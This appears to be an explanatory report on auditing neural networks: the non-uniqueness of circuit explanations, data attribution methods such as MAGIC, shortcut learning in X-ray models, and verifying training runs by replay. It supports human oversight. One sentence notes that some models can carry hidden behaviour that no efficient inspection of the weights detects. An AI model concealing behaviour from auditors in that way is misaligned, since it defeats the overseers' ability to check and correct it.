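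Researchers can also start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they copy a neuron's value from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one reading, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, so larger networks that have to fit many tasks into their weights may also have fewer. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209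 valid circuits in its last few layers.

Stricter criteria would rule out some of these explanations. The removal test that Bushnaq and colleagues use in parameter decomposition penalises any change in the output, even if the decision stays the same. In the example, removing either pair of neurons halves the output for a mismatch from 1 to 0.5, so neither pair would pass as the whole explanation. But nobody has shown that such a test leaves only one explanation for a realistic network.

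### Mahale's experiment

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often such conflicts would arise if analysts had to file their findings, as providers of high-risk systems must file technical documentation under the EU AI Act. In the experiment, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. The model has 32,491 connections between its components, and a circuit is a subset of these connections.

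An analyst who looks for a circuit has to make several choices, such as what should replace the connections left out. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the plan before the main run. The options gave 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search objectives crashed the software, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit good enough to support a claim.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the technical documentation. Each statement recorded whether the early, middle or late layers dominated and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or widely distributed, so there were nine possible statements.

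The flip rate is the probability that two combinations picked at random lead to different statements. If n_c of the N combinations lead to statement c, then:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / [N (N − 1)]

Suppose ten analysts examine a network. Five attribute its behaviour to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analyst and then another, and the two agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of those. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%.

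Mahale proposes that a finding should be fit to file only if at least 1 − α of the analysts make the same statement, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. In the toy case, the most common statement has a share of 50%, so the finding fails even with α at 0.2, which requires eight analysts out of ten to agree. If eight had said "early" and two "late", it would pass, but the flip rate would still be 1 − (56 + 2)/90, or about 36%, so this tolerance is fairly generous.

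The GPT-2 statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, with a share of 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit dominated by early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse circuit dominated by late layers. A regulator who received both would have two contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task.

Requiring every analyst to make the same choice on one point helps less than one might hope:

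| Choice made the same for everyone | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Metric for judging how well a circuit matches the model | 59.4% |
| What replaces the connections left out | 70.1% |
| Objective used to search for connections | 70.2% |
| How close a match is good enough | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts used for comparison | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the sample of prompts | 73.1% |

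### What the flip rate depends on

Circuit size matters more than any of these choices. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, so it is unsurprising that their descriptions differed. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This is still above the 20% threshold Mahale had set in advance for instability, but the drop suggests that a rule about circuit size would remove much of the disagreement.

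The lower figure somewhat understates disagreement because the average includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which all produced the same statement. Random circuits of those sizes also produced only one statement each time, so this agreement is probably weak evidence about GPT-2. At sizes of 2,000 connections or fewer, between 34% and 58% of pairs of equal-sized circuits disagreed when the statement included size.

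With circuit size held fixed, statements from the discovered circuits differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The search therefore finds something real about the model, and Mahale doesn't conclude that the circuits are meaningless. But the search isn't reliable enough for two analysts to give the same account.

The experiment covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. One of the four metrics accounted for 52% of the surviving combinations, because most circuits failed the others. Each option came from published software, but a careful analyst might not combine them in every way the grid allows.

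Under the filing criterion, the provider declares which choices count as defensible. Mahale requires a citation for each option, but a provider could still leave out options that lead to awkward results. A regulator would probably need to set the list or have someone independent review it. Passing would show only that analysts agree, and they could all be wrong if their methods share a flaw.

More data might reduce some of the disagreement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish a lack of identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data, from instability in the estimates, which might not. They repeatedly resampled the same examples and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of their combined connections, and the results were less stable for a model with a billion weights than for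 GPT-2 small. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their experiment can't show how much of the instability more data would remove.

### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Analysts often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with Qwen3-32B, using a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but not whether removing fewer of those neurons, or a different group, would also change the answer.

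*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigated this with groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets. Yavuz gave three smaller models two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz copied in the values of 12 selected neurons from a run on a simpler question, such as who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the simpler question. Copying the values of random neurons never had this effect.

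Changing part of the group was enough to change the answer in all 28 cases. A single neuron was enough in eight of them, and no case needed more than eight neurons. In 17 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Two auditors could therefore name different neurons and each support their claim with a successful experiment.

Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference for its answer was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the result is only suggestive. If credit models behave the same way, alternative explanations would be most common for applicants close to the cut-off, who may have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

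The selected neurons had similar effects when Yavuz reworded a question, but much weaker effects on different questions. This suggests the groups have some connection to the content of the question. An experiment on capital cities shows why an auditor should check for this connection.

In that experiment, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. Zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Good answers depended on the selected neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so replacing them with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. An auditor who skipped this replacement test could take the first result as strong evidence that the neurons store knowledge about capitals.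 The same mistake could lead an auditor to attribute a refusal to neurons that behave the same way for every applicant.

Both experiments were small. The two-step question experiment covered at most 11 questions per model, the capital cities experiment used 20 questions and one model, and no model had more than about 1.7 billion weights. The results also cover only subsets of 12 neurons chosen in advance, so they don't show how many alternatives exist in the rest of the model.

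### Could both auditors be right?

Researchers can accept these findings and still deny that they are a problem. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example when discussing their XOR networks, and acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict or control a network. In the fraud example, each auditor correctly describes half of what the network does.

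Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar case in GPT-2, on the same task that Mahale used. They searched for one circuit, then for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each scored 100% when run alone. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to carry out a task, and that researchers shouldn't call it *the* mechanism.

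Circuits can also look different while carrying out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a word that appeared earlier in a sequence. They searched for circuits three times using common words and three times using rare ones. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections turned up in all three searches with the same kind of word. Yet a circuit from one search did almost exactly as well on the examples from another.

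Makou and colleagues then copied internal values from a run on rare words into a run on common words, or the reverse. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied values at least 94% of the time, which is good evidence that the models handle both kinds of word in the same way. As a check, they trained small networks to switch between two rules. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so their method can detect different mechanisms when they exist.

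The same may not hold for other tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Two auditors who chose different variants might describe mechanisms that really are different.

Mahale tested whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable by comparing which examples each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples on average, but circuits often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

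kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they aren't different ways of carrying out the same computation.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time. If a right answer means preferring the correct name to the other one, as is usual for this task, that is barely better than chance, and two circuits that answered at random would have a kappa near zero. A third of the circuits had only ten connections. The low kappa is a good reason not to accept all 7,561 circuits as true descriptions, since many of them barely do the task.

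It reveals much less about the accurate circuits. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Kappa then depends mostly on the few examples that at least one circuit gets wrong, and the circuits could still handle the rest in the same way. The same problem affects one finding in favour of interchangeable circuits. Makou and colleagues report that circuits in their larger models agreed on 78 to 93% of examples, which is about what the circuits' accuracy would produce by chance. Their experiments with copied values are much more convincing. Nobody seems to have run such experiments on Mahale's accurate circuits alone, so it is unclear whether those circuits are competing explanations or different views of one mechanism.

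Even if both auditors are right, a regulator can't safely rely on either account alone. If the lender in the fraud example disabled neurons 1 and 2 because an auditor had named them as the mechanism, the network would still make the same decisions. Auditors could reduce this risk by repeating the search and reporting what most of the circuits share. In the four larger models that Makou and colleagues studied, connections found under at least three of five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. But the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found have very little in common, so a shared core may not always exist.

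Agreement between auditors also wouldn't prove that they had found everything. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect.

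## Tracing a decision back to the training data

An auditor who understands a network's mechanism may still want to know which training examples led the network to learn it. Data attribution estimates how an output would have changed if certain training examples had been absent or had counted for less. A refused applicant might ask whether the network would have approved the loan if the lender had left its loans from the last recession out of the training data.

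The most reliable way to find out is to retrain the network without those loans. This is often feasible for a credit scorer with a few dozen inputs, but far too expensive for a large language model. Even with a small network, testing 30,000 loans one at a time would require 30,000 training runs. Data attribution methods estimate the result of retraining without doing it.

### The influence function

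Most methods attach a multiplier to each training example, which scales the example's part in the loss. An example with a multiplier of 1 counts in full, one with 0.5 counts half, and one with 0 might as well be absent. The output is then a function f of the multipliers c₁, c₂ and so on. An example's influence is the rate at which the output changes as its multiplier moves away from 1. The influence function assumes that the output keeps changing at this rate however far the multipliers move:

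f(c) ≈ f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂cᵢ) × (cᵢ − 1)

Here f(1) is the output when every multiplier is 1. The formula is a first-order expansion, meaning that it uses only first derivatives. Removing example i sets its multiplier to 0, so the predicted change in the output is −∂f/∂cᵢ. For a group of examples, the predicted change is the sum of the individual predictions. The method comes from classical statistics. Koh and Liang, who ran the experiment mentioned earlier with a single altered image, revived it for neural networks in 2017.

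Three examples are enough to show how it works and how it can fail. Lender A, from the earlier example, fitted a line to (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), where x is the number of years as a customer and the label is the amount repaid in thousands of dollars. Suppose the last label is 6 instead of 3. The average x is now 1 and the average label is 3, so least squares gives:

b = [(−1)(−2) + (0)(−1) + (1)(3)] / [1 + 0 + 1] = 2.5

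a = 3 − 2.5 × 1 = 0.5

The line predicts 5.5 for a two-year customer. Without the last example, it would pass through the other two points and predict 3. If the last example has the multiplier c, solving the least-squares problem gives this prediction at x = 2:

f(c) = 3 + 15c / (1 + 5c)

The derivative is 15 / (1 + 5c)², or about 0.42 when c = 1. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the example would lower the output from 5.5 to about 5.08.

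| Multiplier on (2, 6) | True prediction at x = 2 | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 0.5 | 5.14 | 5.29 |
| 0.2 | 4.50 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.08 |

The estimate is reasonable for small changes in the example's weight but badly wrong for removing it. No other example lies near x = 2, so the line stays close to this one even when its weight is small. Most of the drop comes just before the weight reaches zero, and the slope at c = 1 does not reflect it.

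Statisticians measure this kind of pull by leverage, which is how much the prediction at a point would rise if the point's own label rose by 1. For a fitted line, the leverage is:

h = 1/n + (x − average x)² / (sum of squared deviations of x) = 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6

The last example has high leverage (h = 5/6), so it brings the line to within 0.5 of its label. The first-order estimate of its effect is h times this remaining error, or 5/6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.42. The true effect is h × 0.5 / (1 − h) = 2.5, which is six times as large. An example can therefore look unimportant because its strong influence on the model has made its remaining error small.

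Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct for this in *Rescaled Influence Functions* by dividing each estimate by 1 − h, which gives the exact answer here. They tested the correction on logistic regression models that classified images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The ordinary estimates were typically too small, while the corrected ones closely matched the results of retraining. The ordinary method also understated the effect of mislabelled pictures they added to a training set, such as a car labelled "truck". This matters for audits because a wrong entry for an unusual applicant is the kind of example an auditor would hope to find.

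### One network, or the average of many

A neural network has no simple formula like f(c), and retraining it on the same data can give a different network. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that earlier methods could therefore predict only how a training procedure would behave on average. Such a method might correctly predict that networks trained without the recession loans would usually approve an applicant. But only one network made the decision, and its score may differ from the average for reasons unrelated to those loans.

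Their own method, MAGIC, explains one specific network. It holds the starting weights, the order of the examples and the settings fixed, so that the output depends only on the multipliers. It then works backwards through the training run:

1. Calculate how the output depends on each of the final weights.
2. Go back one training step, load the state of the run at that point and the examples used in that step, and calculate how each example affected the output through that step.
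3. Calculate how the output depends on the state before the step, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up each example's effects over all the steps.

The calculation needs the state of the training run at every step, but saving every state would take an impractical amount of memory. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to robot training, explains that the software rebuilds a missing state by rerunning training from the last checkpoint before it. The rerun reaches the same state only if it uses the same examples in the same order, with the same settings, so the calculation can't be done from just the final weights and unordered training data.

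Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples, retraining with everything else fixed, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the retrained networks in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, where earlier methods did no better than guessing.

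These are impressive results, though the test suits MAGIC. The earlier methods weren't built to explain one particular network, so part of the gap comes from asking them to do so. Removing a random 1% is also a mild change, and MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share removed rose to 20%. An auditor would usually want to remove a group of similar examples, and the effect of that is harder to predict than the effect of removing a random set.

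Later studies show that these methods depend heavily on the right record of the training run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined methods that assume plain gradient descent, although most modern networks are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that also uses earlier gradients. For the language model GPT-2, a formula that matched AdamW raised the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.43 to 0.83.

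*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same blocks of training text by their influence in different runs. When the random seed, the optimizer or the number of examples per step changed, the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. An auditor who had the lender's dataset but retrained with a new seed might therefore produce a list of influential loans almost unrelated to the lender's network. But patterns for whole categories of data carried over between runs, so questions about categories may need a less exact record.

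### What sketching saves

MAGIC requires a separate pass back through training for each output it explains, and each pass takes about three to five times as much computation as training the network. A lender that wanted to explain 500 refusals would need 500 passes.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents SPELL, a method that reduces the number of backward passes by measuring several outputs at once. Because derivatives add up, a single pass can compute the training data's influences on a weighted sum of outputs. SPELL estimates the influences on each output from a limited number of well-chosen sums. It pairs each backward pass with an extra forward pass, so computing time falls somewhat less than the number of backward passes does.

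They tried it on 500 outputs from each of two networks and measured accuracy as above, with 1% of the training data removed:

| Backward passes | Image classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Using a fifth of the passes cuts accuracy roughly in half. That may be acceptable for a first look at many decisions, and SPELL did better than the practical alternatives with the same number of passes. For a single disputed refusal, a full pass makes more sense.

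### The hospital in the X-ray

Some of the clearest cases of tracing a model's behaviour to its data come from medical imaging, and they didn't use influence functions. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network trained on both sources gave an X-ray with pneumonia a higher pneumonia score than one without it 93% of the time. On X-rays from Indiana, which weren't used in training, it did so 82% of the time.

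A possible explanation lay in the dataset, where pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Rating every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 86% on the combined test. The network could do the same if it could recognise the hospital, and a separate network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for both sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

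To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues changed the training data. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Score on the two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 74% | 73% |
| 9% | 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 90% | 64% |

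The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the network performed on the two hospitals it was trained on and the worse it tended to perform on others. Only the make-up of the training data changed, so this is strong evidence that the data caused the difference.

Someone with only the weights could have found that the network responds to metal tokens, and a test on outside X-rays would have shown the drop in accuracy, but neither would have explained why a token should predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons for Mount Sinai's high rate. Most of its X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled its reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Looking through the images by hand, they also found that Mount Sinai's wards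 and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly, and their pneumonia rates differed.

The same problem occurred in networks trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained this way lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Swapping the left-right markers between an infected patient's image and an uninfected patient's image also shifted the predictions. Inspecting the networks showed which features they used, and knowing how the collections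 had been combined explained why those features had worked.

Researchers later began to check datasets directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors for particular image differences, such as sharpness or contrast, to test whether those differences alone can separate infected from uninfected patients. They could in a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, since a detector finds only the kind of difference it was built to detect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* calls shortcut learning a major reason for the lack of clinically useful models a year into the pandemic, and recommends checking the data before training.

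In all these cases, the useful fact about an X-ray was where it came from. A ranked list of influential images would have helped an auditor only if someone had recorded each image's source.

### Long training runs

Data attribution becomes much harder for networks trained from scratch on large amounts of text, most obviously because of the computation required. If training took a month, explaining one output with MAGIC would take the equivalent of another three to five months. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), standard influence functions are impractical for large language models, though approximations that need less computation have been used on models with up to 70 billion weights.

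The calculation can also break down. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a small language model with 86 million weights, which they had trained for 30,518 steps on web text and arithmetic. As the calculation moved back through the run, the derivatives grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At 0.4% per step, a number grows by a factor of more than 10⁵² over the run, and standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers much above 10³⁸. For 45% of the training blocks, the calculation returned no usable number. Capping the derivatives solved that problem, but the resulting predictions had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with the results of retraining, which chance could explain.

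Predictions were much more accurate over short stretches of training. Starting from saved checkpoints of a larger model, Lee and colleagues predicted the effect of removing data from the next 100 steps with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. An auditor with enough checkpoints could therefore study the period in which a model acquired a particular behaviour. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint takes far less computation, but it had almost no predictive value in the same tests.

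MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, which roughly means that doubling a small change in a multiplier should about double its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training methods aren't smooth. A developer can often find a smooth variant, or treat the network after a few hundred steps as the starting point and give up on explaining the influence of data used before then. Neither option is ideal for an auditor who arrives after the lender has deployed its network. Retraining with a smoother method would produce a different network from the one that refused the applicant.

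Smoothness and the right settings don't remove all the error. Deng and colleagues found that the rest grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between an example and the end of training. For a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion weights, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried and 0.28 at the highest.

### Effects spread over many examples

Networks learn many rules from a large number of examples rather than a few identifiable ones. If a credit model learned from nearly every loan in its dataset that low-income borrowers default more often, removing any single loan would change almost nothing. A list of the ten most influential loans would then misrepresent where the rule came from.

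Adding up individual effects doesn't solve this, even when each one is exactly right. Suppose lender A's data contained two identical copies of (2, 6). The line would predict 5.73 at x = 2, and removing one copy would lower this by 0.23. Adding the two effects gives an expected drop of 0.45 for removing both, but the true drop is 2.73, because when only one copy is removed, the other still keeps the line close to that point.

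*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) argues that methods that add up the effects of individual examples are unreliable when many closely related examples are removed, such as all of one artist's work. An auditor asking about every loan from one branch would face the same problem. Gunn's method includes higher-order terms, which capture how examples act together. In theory, its error can be made as small as needed, but halving the error roughly quadruples the computing and storage required.

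The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. They shrink slowly in the example with the original three points, where each term in the predicted drop is 5/6 of the one before. Even ten terms would give a prediction of 3.40, when the true value is 3. Gunn found that the assumption held in a few experiments with a minimal language model called microgpt. Nobody yet knows whether it holds for large models.

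A category of training examples can matter even when the average influence of its members is near zero. Lee and colleagues used arithmetic data that included worked examples. Their individual influences were often large but averaged out near zero, because some helped and others hurt. When the researchers removed all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Even so, an auditor who looked only at the average influence would have wrongly concluded that this category hardly mattered.

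### When the model produces its own training data

All of these methods assume that removing one example would leave the rest of the training data unchanged. This fails in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. It tries out answers or actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to produce more of what scored well, so removing one attempt could change the ones that follow.

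Suppose a developer trains a hiring assistant this way, and a program scores each assessment the assistant writes. An auditor wants to know the effect of one assessment from the first day. Deleting it from the log and replaying the rest would give the wrong answer, because the assistant had learned from it before writing the later assessments. Without it, the assistant might have written different assessments and learned from those. *RL-IF* (2026) describes how a change to one training occurrence alters the later weights and, through them, the data the model then generates.

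*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) traces influence one training round at a time. Within a round, the model learns from a fixed batch of its own attempts, so the usual attribution methods apply. Each record in the batch includes the situation, the action taken, the reward and the probability the model had given that action. The analysis can identify which attempts helped or hurt in that round, but it doesn't follow their effects into later rounds.

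To follow those effects, an auditor would have to let the model generate new attempts and score them. The old log contains no rewards for answers the model never gave, so the auditor also needs the code or the separate model that calculated the rewards. If human raters gave the scores, nobody can rerun that part exactly. The reward code also shows what the developer was rewarding, which a list of scores may not reveal, much as the definition of default shows what a credit model was trained to predict.

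### A cause need not be a justification

Some of the strongest causes that data attribution finds are mistakes in the training data. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) notes that examples with large influence across many predictions are often outliers or mislabelled. In the three-point example, a clerk might have typed 6 instead of 3 when entering the point (2, 6). The main cause of the prediction of 5.5 would then be an error, and finding it would be a reason to correct the model.

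A training example can also be accurate and still be a bad reason for a decision. The loan officer's ratings behind lender B's model, for example, could be correct records of unfair decisions. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, the influential examples behind the asthma rule presumably included asthmatic patients who survived. Their records were accurate but didn't justify treating asthmatics as low-risk.

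## What must be recorded for a training run to be checked

The methods for tracing a decision to its training data depend on an accurate record of the training run. That record usually comes from the organisation under investigation. It therefore has to be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the training, and the auditor needs a way to verify it.

### What a complete record holds

For a credit model, a complete training record would include the following:

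| Item | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the training data | A later version may have extra, missing or corrected loans |
| The labels and the rules for assigning them | The weights don't show whether a label recorded a repayment or an official's rating |
| The code that filtered and prepared the data | It determines which applicants the network never saw and what each input number means |
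| The order of the examples | Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left |
| The random seeds and the method that turns them into random numbers | They fix the starting weights and every other random choice |
| The settings, including the schedule for the learning rate | The same gradient moves a weight further when the learning rate is higher |
| The software versions and the hardware | Different machines can round the same sum differently |
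| Complete checkpoints | They are the starting points for replay |
| Evaluation results and the test data | They show which weaknesses the developer knew about before release |
| Human approvals and exceptions | They show who accepted a known risk, and on what conditions |

The record must include the code that prepares the data, which is easy to overlook. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), an audit of models for running electricity grids, points out that testing a trained model requires the exact preparation steps and the order of the input columns as well as the weights. The toy credit scorer expects income first and missed payments second. If an auditor reversed them, the applicant who earns $30,000 and missed two payments would score 0.04 instead of 0.43, and the auditor could not detect the mistake from the weights.

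A recorded seed may not be enough to reproduce the order of the examples. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that standard data-loading software changes the order when the developer changes the number of machines. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different kinds of chips, because each kind has its own generator. For their own language model, they used a generator that calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so any machine can regenerate the order of the documents from the seed.

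### Why saved weights are not enough

An auditor can't replay part of a training run from saved weights alone if the developer used AdamW, which also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares.

A simplified optimizer with only the first average shows why this matters. Suppose it updates the average by the rule

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current gradient

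and then subtracts the learning rate times the new average from the weight. In the toy scorer, the weight from neuron B to the output was −1.0, its gradient was −0.86 and the learning rate was 0.1. If the old average was 0.5, the new one is 0.45 − 0.086, or about 0.36, and the weight moves to −1.04. An auditor who has only the weights, and sets the old average to zero, gets a new average of −0.086 and moves the weight to −0.99. That is the wrong direction, and every later step builds on the error.

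*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a checkpoint must contain for training to resume correctly: the weights, the optimizer's two running averages and step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data.

Even with a complete checkpoint, two machines may get different results, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can therefore change the sum. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips group the numbers differently. *OVIG* (2026), which describes a system for verifying training by replay, notes that an honest developer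 and an honest auditor may get slightly different results for this reason.

### Checking a record by replay

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers of large models keep a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the ordered data and a series of checkpoints, so that governments could verify that the run followed agreed rules. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the underlying problem as proof-of-training-data, meaning any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights.

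Choi and colleagues point out that a government that checked every training run by repeating it in full, which would be the most direct method, would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. They suggest replaying a few segments and using cheaper tests on the rest. One test relies on the fact that language models tend to do better for a while on text they have just trained on. If the developer reports that a batch of text came just before a certain checkpoint, the model's advantage on that batch should be greatest at that checkpoint. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and several other models, and it became clearer as the models got larger. They estimate that running their new tests on 1% of the data would cost 1.3% as much as the training.

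Choi and colleagues also calculate the random seed from the dataset, so that changing a single bit of one example changes the starting weights and the order of the data. This makes it very hard to substitute another dataset after the fact. They acknowledge that their tests can miss small amounts of undeclared data. The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.

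ReplayAudit, which Xia and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed for fine-tuning that a client pays another company to do. For example, a lender might hire a contractor to adapt a language model to its correspondence with customers. The check would go as follows:

1. **Commit.** Before training, the lender and the contractor agree on the base model, the data and the settings, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches it.
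2. **Train.** At each step, the contractor records fingerprints of the examples used and of the state of the run before and after, along with measurements such as the loss. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, which fixes their order. The contractor also saves a complete checkpoint every few steps.
3. **Seal.** After the last step, the contractor hands over one fingerprint that covers all the entries and another for the final weights. If anyone changes the record later, it will no longer match.
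4. **Draw.** Only now does the auditor choose which steps to check, using random numbers from a public source. The contractor could not have known during training which steps would come up.
5. **Replay.** The auditor loads the last checkpoint before a chosen step, verifies its fingerprint and reruns the training up to that step.
6. **Compare.** The recalculated state and measurements have to match the record exactly at every replayed step.

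An auditor can also compare the fingerprint of the final weights with that of the model the lender is running, to check whether the record belongs to that model.

Xia and colleagues tested a simpler version, which generates its own random numbers and doesn't prove that each batch came from the agreed dataset. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss, a false update size, and an update that never took place. The verifier drew ten steps at random and rejected the run at the eighth, where the recorded update size was zero but the recalculated size was 0.085. This took about two and a half minutes, while the training took six. Checks aimed directly at the other two faults also found them.

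In separate experiments, all 2,100 replayed steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights matched to the last bit. This is good evidence that exact replay is practical for fine-tuning on matching hardware and software. All of these runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Training the seven-billion-weight model took 13 to 50% longer than usual, almost entirely because of the software settings that make results repeatable. Recording the fingerprints and checkpoints added less than 1%.

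### How many steps to check

An auditor who replays only some of the steps may miss a fault. If k of the N steps are faulty and the auditor draws s steps at random, the chance of drawing at least one faulty step is:

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N, so the fraction is the share of possible draws that contain no faulty step. Xia and colleagues work this out for ten draws from a run of 200 steps:

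| Faulty steps | Chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.8% |
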